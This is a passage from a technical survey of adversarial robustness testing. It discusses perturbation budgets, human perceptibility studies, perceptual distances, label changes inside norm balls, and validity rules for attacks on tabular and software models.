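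A check like that would have caught the error that Fort describes. In 2024 researchers reported reducing a defence's accuracy almost to zero at 8/255. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each of which measured the limit from the image altered in the previous round. The total change was 8 levels after one round, 15.8 after two and 23.6 after three, and it could reach 160. The researchers acknowledged the mistake. Fort, who co-invented the defence, then measured more than 20% accuracy when the attack stayed within 8/255 of the original image, but he tested a much stronger version of the model than the one they had attacked. His figure is preliminary and doesn't show how the original version would have fared. In their retitled paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the researchers maintain that the defence's own first evaluation was untrustworthy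 for other reasons.

### Pixel limits and the L1 ball

Restricting pixels to their valid range barely changes the norm ball for a small L-infinity budget on a mid-grey image, but it severely cuts the L1 ball. Without pixel limits, an L1 budget of 12 would let a single value change by 12. With them, no value can change by more than 1, and the largest L2 norm of any allowed perturbation drops from 12 to √12, or about 3.5.

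Shirian and colleagues tested the effect of tightening this cut on purpose, by keeping the total L1 budget fixed and capping the change to any one value. L1 attacks tend to make a few large changes, and many people read an L1 result as a measure of resistance to such changes. After each step of the attack, the program reduces the size of every change by the same amount, then trims each change to fit the cap and the pixel range. It chooses the amount so that the total after trimming fits the budget.

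Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinary model and dataset, capping the change to any single value at 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. On one CIFAR-10 network, an attack succeeded on 96.0% of images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. An L1 failure is therefore poor evidence that a model is particularly weak against a few drastic changes, since the same model usually fails when the attack spreads the same total change over more values. Results varied more for models trained to resist attacks, and no single cap suited all of them.

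The attack has to stay within the limits throughout its search. When the program instead ran the uncapped attack and trimmed the finished perturbation, the success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower, because the attack could not compensate for the trimmed amount by changing the input elsewhere. A tester who trims to the pixel range only at the end will also overestimate robustness.

### Whether people notice the change

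If the budget is meant to keep changes invisible, the natural way to set it is to ask people whether they can see them. Three studies did this at several budget sizes.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 online participants 50 bird photographs each, one at a time, and asked whether each photograph was perturbed. Xu and colleagues showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs, an original beside its altered copy, and asked which was perturbed. The volunteers could also answer "both images are the same". In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs and rated the difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying).

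| Task | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, one at a time: share spotted | under half | over half | over 80% | – |
| Faces, in pairs: share correct | – | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Pose images, in pairs: average rating | below 2 | below 2 | below 2 | above 2.5 |

Surprisingly, people spotted changes at 8/255 more often in bird photographs shown alone than in faces shown beside the original. The survey designs partly explain this. Each bird survey contained ten photographs in five versions, from untouched to 8/255, so participants could compare versions from memory. They had also seen an example at 8/255 before they started. Four in five of the pictures were altered, and a participant who suspected all of them would have been scored as detecting every perturbation. Detection rates like these therefore mean little without the false-alarm rate on untouched images.

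In the face study, Xu and colleagues treat a score of 35% at 4/255 as chance level for three answers, and conclude that the change is invisible. But every pair contained an altered image, so "both images are the same" was always wrong. A participant who saw no difference would score 0% by saying so and 50% by guessing between left and right. A score of 35% could mean that everyone guessed among the three answers, or that some people saw the change in about a third of the pairs.

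An average rating below 2 for the pose images also doesn't show that people couldn't see the difference. If nine people in ten rate a difference 2 and the tenth rates it 1, the average is 1.9 even though nearly everyone has seen it.

The visibility of a perturbation depends at least as much on the attack as on the budget. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), 110 online workers per attack judged whether faces had been digitally altered. At a budget of 16, the majority verdict was right for 55% of the images under one attack and 95% under another. The changes averaged 4.4 in magnitude under the first attack and 11.6 under the second. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), the average change at 16/255 likewise ranged from about 8 to 15 levels across five attacks. An L-infinity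 budget limits only the largest change, and an attack that pushes every value to the limit is easier to see than one that pushes only some.

The studies also differ in what was inspected and who inspected it. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts inspected physical examples and settled by majority vote on imperceptible budgets of 16/255 in L-infinity, 20 in L1, 2 in L2 and a single change in L0. *Busting the Paper Ballot* had classed perturbations of 16/255 and above as visible. The 8/255 budget became standard for 32-pixel thumbnails, which neither the bird study nor the face study tested. The bird photographs were 224 pixels across and the faces were high-resolution.

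Together, the studies suggest that 2/255 usually escapes notice and that careful viewers often see 16/255, but they don't support a general threshold in between. A tester who needs one should measure it with the actual attack, images and viewing conditions. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes a way to do this. Each participant rates a mixture of real and modified images on a five-point confidence scale, and the analysis drops anyone who fails two or more of six attention checks. It is also useful to correct detection rates for false alarms and insert an obviously different pair every ten trials, as in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022).

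### Noticing is different from misreading

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful attacks. That holds only if someone is looking at the input and would act on noticing the change. Guards at a door might act, but people watching a pirated boxing match would not. Where nobody would act, the relevant limit is the perturbation size at which the input stops serving the attacker's purpose or its correct label changes.

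People can see a perturbation clearly and still read the picture correctly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants made relatively few errors when classifying single altered images, even at 16 levels. With perturbations of 32 levels and unlimited time, people confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of trials. The error rate was 8.9% when the same perturbations were flipped upside down, which largely removes their effect on networks.

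Very small changes can also influence people. In another experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, about 390 participants saw two altered copies of one picture, such as an omelette, and had to say which looked more like a cat. One copy had a perturbation designed to make networks classify it as a cat, and the other had a perturbation towards a different class. With a budget of 2 levels, people chose the "cat" copy in 52% of trials, reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network not used to design the perturbations selected it in 85.3%. The effect on people is far too weak to change what they would call the picture.

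Fort gives a more troubling example at the customary budget of 8/255. At a lecture, the audience looked at two images altered within that budget and picked a class for each from a short list. Most mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. This was an informal test on two selected images, so it can't show how often such confusions happen, but it is enough to show that people don't always see the original class after a change within 8/255. Some "successful attacks" may therefore be images whose correct label is open to dispute.

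*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) already tested whether people misread altered images. In the study, 349 online participants read MNIST digits with varying shares of their pixels changed, which is an L0 budget. The paper set its threshold at 14.29%, or 112 of 784 pixels, above which the participants' classification rate dropped to 71%. A hundred altered pixels are easy to see in a small digit, but the threshold concerned legibility, which the label depends on.

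### Perceptual distances

Since no Lp norm matches human vision closely, some researchers measure the change in other ways. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images for brightness, contrast and pattern, and gives 1 for identical images. LPIPS passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ, giving 0 for identical images. In *RAID*, SSIM falls and LPIPS rises steadily as the budget grows.

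| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| *RAID*, attack at 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| *RAID*, attack at 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| *RAID*, attack at 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Confidence attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Saving as a high-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |

The last three rows are from Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who included the two harmless operations for comparison. The attack and the crop are about the same distance from the original under LPIPS, but the crop is almost three times as far away as the attack under SSIM, though few people would object to cropping two pixels. A limit on SSIM strict enough to exclude the attack would also exclude the crop. These figures are averages, and individual images vary widely. LPIPS reached 0.385 for one of the images attacked at 8/255.

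Turning such a score into a verdict of "invisible" requires a cut-off. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* takes one from earlier work: people can't see a change if SSIM is above 0.985 and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is above 40 decibels. By the first criterion, the high-quality JPEG in the table would count as visibly altered, assuming that both papers compute SSIM in the same way. The second criterion is an L2 budget in disguise. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

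$$\text{PSNR} = -20\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

so 40 decibels corresponds to an L2 length of 0.01√n, which is 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on ImageNet. The paper applied its criteria to attacks at 2/255 in L-infinity. Such an attack can't score below 42 decibels, so it was bound to pass the second one.

*RAID* and Shirian and colleagues both caution that a low LPIPS score shows that measured distortion is low, not that people can't see the change. LPIPS is also awkward as a budget. An Lp ball is simple enough that a short calculation can move an image outside it to the nearest allowed point. The set of images within an LPIPS distance of 0.1 is harder to describe because a second neural network defines it, and a certificate would have to cover the behaviour of both networks. Perceptual distances are more useful after the attack, for picking out the altered images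 that a person should inspect.

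## Checking that the correct answer stays the same inside the budget

A norm-ball test scores every altered input against the original input's label, which is valid only if no change within the budget alters the correct label. Certificates depend on the same assumption, because an unchanged prediction can be wrong if the correct label has changed.

### How a ball that is too large rewards wrong answers

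In the parts-camera example, suppose that a crack darkens the first pixel, and that a part is cracked whenever this pixel is below 0.3. Image C, (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), shows a sound part and lies 0.2 from this boundary. An L-infinity budget of 0.28 therefore admits (0.25, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), which shows a cracked part. A perfect model labels this image "cracked", but the test counts that as an error because it still expects "sound". A model that answers "sound" throughout the ball passes the test and can have a valid certificate, although it mislabels the cracked part.

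*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) distinguishes two ways a model can go wrong inside the ball. The model can change its prediction when the correct label has stayed the same (a sensitivity example), or keep its prediction when the correct label has changed (an invariance example).

| Case | Correct label | Model's prediction | What the test records |
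|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity example | same | changes | error |
| Invariance example | changes | same | pass |
| Model follows a real change | changes | changes to match | error |

The test gets the last two rows backwards. Whether they can occur depends on the size of the smallest perturbation that gives an input x a different correct label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \text{ is a different class}\}$$

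Here O is the correct label, in practice the label people would choose. Images that people can't label don't count as a different class. If the budget is smaller than ε*(x), the original label is correct for every image in the ball that people can label. If the budget is larger, a model can pass at x only by mislabeling at least one image in the ball.

The extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No perturbation can change its prediction, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs would reveal this failure. The failure is harder to detect in a model that classifies ordinary inputs well but keeps the same prediction for nearby inputs whose correct answer is different.

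### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such models on MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks already withstood large perturbations. To build an invariance example from a test digit, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, picked the closest match, and altered the test digit to resemble it. Under L-infinity, the alteration used the whole budget. Under L0, the program grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried subsets of them, looking for a small change that would turn, say, an 8 into a 3. The program didn't use a model to build the images, so the same images could test any model.

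The program altered 100 test digits for each norm. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

| Budget | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
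|---|---|---|
| L0 (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% | – |
| L-infinity 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Careless labeling can't explain these figures. Everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

One published model had a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. Its answers matched the original labels on 96% of the program's 100 examples at that budget, but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade examples. A model that never changed its answer would agree with people about as often, because people saw a different digit from the original in 37% of the program's examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

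If the handmade sample is representative, 88% of the balls contain a digit whose correct label has changed. The model's answer is provably constant in 87% of the balls, so at least 88 + 87 − 100 = 75% have both properties, and the model is wrong somewhere in each of these. Its true robust accuracy at 0.4 is therefore at most about 25%. A sample of 50 is small, but even if the true share of relabelable digits were only 76%, the limit would be 37%. The proof of 87% is valid, but it shows that the model's answer stays the same within a ball, not that the answer is correct throughout it.

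### Why robust training can make this worse

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs with their original labels, made the networks less likely to change their answer when the correct label changed. Among the program's examples at 0.3 whose correct label had changed, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% and a network trained to withstand 0.3 agreed on none. Those figures come from only about twenty images, but Tramèr and colleagues also found that agreement fell steadily as the training budget grew. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on invariance examples at 0.3 and above, so training with a modest budget can make a network worse on changes larger than that budget.

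Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern on 100 handmade digits. Training a network on both kinds of example at once recovered part of the loss.

| Training | Accuracy under a PGD attack at 0.3 | Accuracy on invariance examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
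| Both kinds together | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that ignores such changes but still classifies ordinary digits well. It first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves one across the threshold. The same step also erases grey strokes of brightness 0.4 on a black background. Adding such strokes to a 1 may make a person read it as a 4, but the classifier still processes it as an ordinary 1 because the strokes have been erased.

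The dataset can make this more likely. The number of bright pixels should be a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but Tramèr and colleagues found that in MNIST's tidy, centred images it is a fairly good one, and noise of 0.4 doesn't disturb it. They call such a clue an overly robust feature. In their mathematical version, the correct label is the sign of a first feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, which is +1 or −1, matches the label almost always in the cleaned-up dataset but only about half the time in the world at large. A model that uses only the second feature scores nearly 100% on the dataset and withstands L-infinity changes of 0.99, even though a change of just over 0.5 is enough to flip the correct label.

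### Why a better distance is not a way out

It would help to replace the norm with a distance that follows meaning, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With such a distance, you could store one labeled example of each class and give each new input the label of the nearest example, which would always be correct. Perceptual distances such as LPIPS can be better than a norm, but they can't be perfect until someone has built a perfect classifier.

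The lemma still allows a safe budget, because a ball smaller than ε*(x) contains no other class, whatever the norm. But such a ball leaves out many harmless changes. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A model that is robust to every change at that distance must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch, while a test with a smaller budget doesn't check whether the model withstands the noise.

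### Disputed images at the customary budget

The budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST are large. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found trouble at the customary 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They wanted to know why robust accuracy there was still only about 71% after a decade of work. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted formulas to the results. With data of perfect quality, one of these formulas has the form

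$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Their best network reached 73.71% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which was a record at the time. The formula predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing anyone spent.

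To find out why, they examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labeled each one. They counted an image as valid if two of these four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human labelers made the same mistake as the network. The attack had produced a clear picture of another class, as with the house that Fort's lecture audience took for a road. The rest of the invalid images didn't clearly show anything.

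Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%. The study estimates that an average person would score 90.46% on all 10,000 images, close to the predicted plateau. This is a best case because it assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. The raters were a few members of the team. Their average scores imply that they also misread at least a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some of the 727 invalid images were probably unclear before the attack.

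The corrected score of 79.49% may be too high for two reasons. An invalid image doesn't show that the network is robust around the original image, because the ball may also contain a valid image that fools it. The raters also saw only images that the network had got wrong, so their checks could raise the score but never lower it. Those images can't include invariance examples, so if an attack had turned a cat into a dog and the network still answered "cat", the image would be among the 7,371 passes.

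### Which perturbations change what people see

Two years earlier, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treated 8/255 as safe on CIFAR-10, 16/255 as safe for some images but not others, and 32/255 as often large enough to change the correct label. They based this on how the altered images looked, without a survey. The 727 disputed images suggest that 8/255 is not entirely safe, at least when the attack targets a very robust network.

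Whether a perturbation of a given length changes people's answers depends greatly on the network it was designed against. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people ImageNet photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. Perturbations of L2 length 30 designed against a robust network left about 90% of answers no longer matching the original category, while perturbations of the same length designed against an ordinary network had very little effect. Attacks aimed at a chosen category made people pick it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

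A perturbation of length 30 is ten times the customary ImageNet budget and, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 20 levels. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the customary budget is unsafe, but it does suggest that the problem will grow as networks become more robust. Patterns that mean nothing to people can fool an ordinary network, but an attack on a robust one has to add features that people also use, so more of the successful attacks will produce images whose correct label is debatable.

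*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared robust networks with people on 1,008 generated pictures, each made so that two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed about it. Sixty people chose between the two networks' answers, with ten judgements per picture. Because the two networks always gave opposite answers, average agreement with people had to be 50%, and each of four networks scored between 48.6% and 51.3%. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robustness at 4/255 had not given these networks the same class boundaries as people.

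The mismatch is even larger far from real photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated how many independent directions of variation exist among the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. The estimate for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class. More robust networks had lower figures, but even the best accepted vastly more images than people would. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 images by an L2 length of 16, which is 32 times the customary budget, while keeping the network's answer the same. The network still scored 100% against the original labels, but five volunteers recognised only about 8% of the images, and adversarial training didn't help. An ordinary norm-ball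 test would not find this fault because the changes are far outside its budget.

### The reply that classes are far apart

The main defence of customary budgets is that real images of different classes differ by much more than the size of the perturbations. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label.

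| Dataset | Budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for the last two datasets exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. *OCCAM* (2024) found 8 such duplicates among 40,000 ImageNet images.

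Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and prove that a perfectly robust classifier then exists at a budget of r. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An image moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. A model therefore doesn't have to trade accuracy for robustness on such data.

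This result is consistent with the experiments with people. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues consider a budget of 0.1, while Tramèr and colleagues changed the labels people gave at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. The proof also assumes that the original label is correct throughout the ball, so it shows that a model can pass the test but not that the label the test requires is always correct.

An image is closer to the class boundary than to the nearest image of another class in the dataset. If two digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, the image halfway between them is 0.369 from each, and it can't be a correct example of both classes. A budget of 0.4 allows this image as a perturbation of either digit, so the correct label changes for at least one of them. Half the smallest distance between images of different classes is therefore an upper limit on the safe budget, and the true limit can be much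 lower.

L-infinity distances between photographs are also large for reasons unrelated to their class. Two photographs of the same cat can be far apart if one bright spot moves. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an image can be closer to an image from another class than to others in its own, even in a dataset whose classes are separated. A large gap between classes mostly shows that the dataset contains only a small fraction of possible images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that closer images may exist but be too rare to turn up in a test set. An attack may still find them because it searches for them instead of sampling at random.

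### Auditing the labels

A tester can check a chosen budget before relying on it.

1. Measure the smallest distance between differently labeled inputs, in the norm of the test. If the budget is more than half of it, the original label can't be right throughout every ball. A smaller budget still needs the remaining steps.

2. Draw a random sample of test inputs. Add a separate group of likely problem cases, such as low-contrast images and photographs of small objects, and report its results separately.

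3. Alter each input in several ways, using the full budget: a targeted attack on a robust network, a blend towards the nearest input of another class, and editing by hand. Include images from the actual test, both passes and failures. Random noise alone would make almost any budget look safe.

4. Ask at least ten people from outside the team what each image shows, not whether it looks altered. Borji's protocol offers every class plus "cannot tell", mixes in unaltered images and random noise of the same size, and never shows anyone two versions of the same picture. Reznik and colleagues also screened out careless raters by their speed, their mistakes on obvious images, inconsistent answers to repeated images and long runs of the same answer. This removed 4 of 64 people.

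5. Fix the rule for a verdict in advance. With a threshold of 70%, an image has a new label if at least 70% of raters agree on one, keeps its label if at least 70% choose the original, and is otherwise unclear. Apply the same rule to the unaltered images and exclude those that people can't read.

6. Correct the score in both directions. Suppose a model passes on 700 of 1,000 images. The raters find that 75 of the 300 failures rest on invalid images. They also find that 35 of the 700 passes have an admissible image with a new label on which the model keeps its old answer. Those 35 become failures. The attack should search again for valid images in the other 75 cases, which become passes only if it finds none. The score is then between 66.5% and 74%, depending on that second search.

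People have to supply the labels in steps 5 and 6. When Rauter and colleagues retrained an ordinary network on 500 invariance examples using labels from the program that made them, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With labels from ten people instead, accuracy fell only to 95.0%.

If more than a few labels change, the simplest remedy is a smaller budget. If none change in 300 randomly drawn inputs, the methods used can probably change the correct label of fewer than 1% of inputs. A more skilful editor might still change the labels of others, as happened with the handmade digits at 0.4.

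## Writing validity rules for tables, network traffic and software

Any grid of pixel values between 0 and 1 is an image, so once a tester trims a norm ball to the pixel range, everything left in it is a possible input. Rows of a table are different because their fields depend on one another. A lender's record of a loan, for example, contains the amount, the monthly interest rate r, the number of months t and the monthly instalment. The amount, rate and term determine the instalment:

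$$\text{instalment} = \text{amount} \times \frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If an attack raises the amount to 10,500 and changes no other field, the record describes a loan that can't exist, because the instalment on those terms would be 348.75. Changing the instalment field to 348.75 repairs the record.

Almost every record in the ball around this one is invalid for the same reason. Suppose instalments in the data span a range of 1,600 and an L-infinity budget lets each field change by up to 1% of its range. The attack can set the instalment anywhere from 316.14 to 348.14. That interval contains 3,201 values to the nearest cent, and at most one of them is correct for any given amount, rate and term.

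### Kinds of rule

The loan formula is a domain constraint, a rule that every real input of a given kind obeys. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) presents attacks built around four kinds of rule: types, ranges, unchangeable fields and relations between fields. A realistic test also needs to account for the effort or money each change requires from the attacker.

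| Kind of rule | Example | What an attack may do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | a card is a Visa or a Mastercard | make it 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard |
| Range | a network packet holds at most 1,500 bytes | send 4,000 bytes |
| Unchangeable field | a borrower can't edit credit-bureau records | erase a missed payment |
| Relation | open accounts can't outnumber total accounts | report 12 open accounts out of 9 |
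| Cost | a new web address may mean buying a domain | treat it as no dearer than an extra space |

The half-Visa card results from one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An attack designed for images changes these values to fractions. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports a related failure in a field called "State". After an image attack without rules, the altered records ended up with about 800 in every category, which the paper takes as a sign of invalid data. A version of the same attack with rules produced only valid records.

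Types, ranges and relations between fields determine which records can exist. Which fields can't be changed, and how hard or expensive the others are to change, depends on the attacker, so those constraints belong in the threat model. For example, a dishonest bank employee could edit fields that a borrower can't.

A test should include a validity rule only if something enforces that rule. If the lender's software calculates the instalment, applicants can't submit a wrong one. But if applicants enter the instalment themselves and nobody checks it, a record with a wrong instalment is a working attack, and a test that excludes such records will miss a real weakness.

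A modified input can satisfy every validity rule and still have a different correct label. If a loan applicant reports a higher income, the loan is safer if they got a raise, but not if they are lying. The record is identical in both cases, so the tester has to state which one the test represents. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the correct label stays the same.

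### Measuring a change after repair

Repairing the loan record also changes the size of the perturbation. Before repair, only the amount differs from the original record, by 500. After repair, the instalment also differs, by 16.61, so the L0 size rises from 1 to 2. The effect on the other norms depends on the units of each field.

| Units | L-infinity before | L-infinity after | L2 before | L2 after |
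|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields in whole currency units | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500.3 |
| Instalment in cents | 500 | 1,661 | 500 | 1,734 |
| Amount divided by 40,000, instalment by 1,600 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0162 |
| Amount divided by 40,000, instalment by 400 | 0.0125 | 0.0415 | 0.0125 | 0.0434 |

The repaired record describes the same loan in the third and fourth rows, but an L-infinity budget of 0.02 allows it in the third and forbids it in the fourth because the divisors differ. A tester might get the divisor of 1,600 from the full range of instalments and 400 from their standard deviation. A budget for tabular data is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes the divisors.

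Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, an attack system for tabular models, divide the change in each ordered field by that field's range, R:

$$\text{size}(\delta) = \max_i \left|\frac{\delta_i}{R_i}\right|$$

They cap this size at 1/30 of a field's range and separately try to keep the number of changed fields low. The range is a crude measure of effort, since a change of 1/30 may be easy in one field and hard in another.

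Categories have no natural distance between them. Under plain one-hot encoding, changing a Visa to a Mastercard turns one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a change with an L2 size of √2, or about 1.41. An L2 budget of 0.5 on these columns would therefore forbid every change of category, even those that are easy to make. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid this by leaving categories out of the size formula and counting them only toward the number of changed fields.

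### The row and the real object

A phishing detector often classifies a web page using only a row of measurements that software extracts from it, such as the length of the page's address and the share of its links that lead nowhere. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of possible rows the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. An attack on the row produces only a list of numbers, but the attacker needs a web page that has those measurements and still steals passwords.

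There may be no web page that matches an altered row of features. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a row in which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Even when a matching page exists, software generally can't build it from the row, though it can compute the row from the page.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that a tester has to specify about changes to the real object:

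1. Which changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
2. What the object must still do, checked by running tests on it. A malicious program, for example, must still do its damage.
3. Whether it would look genuine to a person who inspected it.
4. Which automatic clean-up it must survive, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

Meeting these requirements usually changes more of the row than the attacker intended. To add one function call to a program, the attacker may also have to add its parameters and the libraries it needs, and each addition can alter other fields. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features, written η. If x is the original row and δ the change the attacker wanted, the altered object produces

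$$x + \delta + \eta$$

The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and it may push the model's score in either direction.

They also prove that if a successful attack on the real object exists, so does a successful attack on the row under the row's own rules. A proof that no valid row fools the model therefore also rules out successful attacks on real objects, as long as the rules aren't so strict that they exclude rows a real object could produce. A row that fools the model may not correspond to any real object, so a successful attack on the row doesn't guarantee one on the object unless the attacker can set every field freely, as with the pixels of a digital image.

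### Making an attack obey the rules

One method is to penalise broken rules during the search. The attack then tries to raise the model's loss minus a penalty for each broken rule, instead of the loss alone. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues turn rules into penalties as follows.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| a equals b | the difference between a and b, ignoring sign |
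| two rules must both hold | the sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two rules must hold | the smaller penalty |

The loan record with the amount of 10,500 and the old instalment has a penalty of 16.61, and the repaired record has none. An attack using this method can still produce invalid records, because it can accept a small violation in return for a larger loss. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested an attack of this kind on a loan-scoring network, and the network's accuracy stayed at 68.3%. Their own gradient attack, CAPGD, reduced it to 0.2%.

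CAPGD keeps the penalties but also repairs the record after every step. When a field must equal a formula, CAPGD overwrites the field with the formula's value. It also adjusts its step size during the attack and starts from two points. On another loan network, accuracy under attack was 6.3% with the repair and 30.4% without it. The repair made almost no difference on phishing addresses or hospital records.

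Other programs repair records in similar ways. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe FENCE, an attack that updates each family of dependent fields together. CaFA uses a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. CaFA holds most fields fixed and lets the solver change the rest, starting with those that the rules restrict least. Because every extra change may undo the attack, CaFA uses binary search to look for the smallest number of fields that the solver has to change, up to half of them.

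Repair can also push a record over the budget, as in the fourth row of the units table, so the attack has to measure the record again after repair. The Constrained Adaptive Attack does this, and counts a success only if the final record obeys every rule, fools the model and is within the budget.

The third method is to edit the real object and recompute its row after each edit. The search can try random edits and learn which ones help, or use the model's gradient to choose promising ones. Every row it produces belongs to a real object, but the tester still has to check that the object works. A tool that edits Android programs also can't edit phishing pages, so most general benchmarks edit rows directly.

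### Rules written by hand

The Constrained Adaptive Attack runs CAPGD first because it is fast. Where CAPGD fails, it runs MOEVA, a slower evolutionary search that produces successive generations of altered records and keeps those that do best at fooling the model, obeying the rules and staying near the original. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, used the combined attack to test more than 200 models on five datasets. Two of the networks, TabNet and TabTransformer, gave these results after ordinary training, with an L2 budget of 0.5.

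| Dataset | Fields | Rules | TabNet: no attack / attacked | TabTransformer: no attack / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 93.4% / 11.0% | 93.6% / 8.9% |
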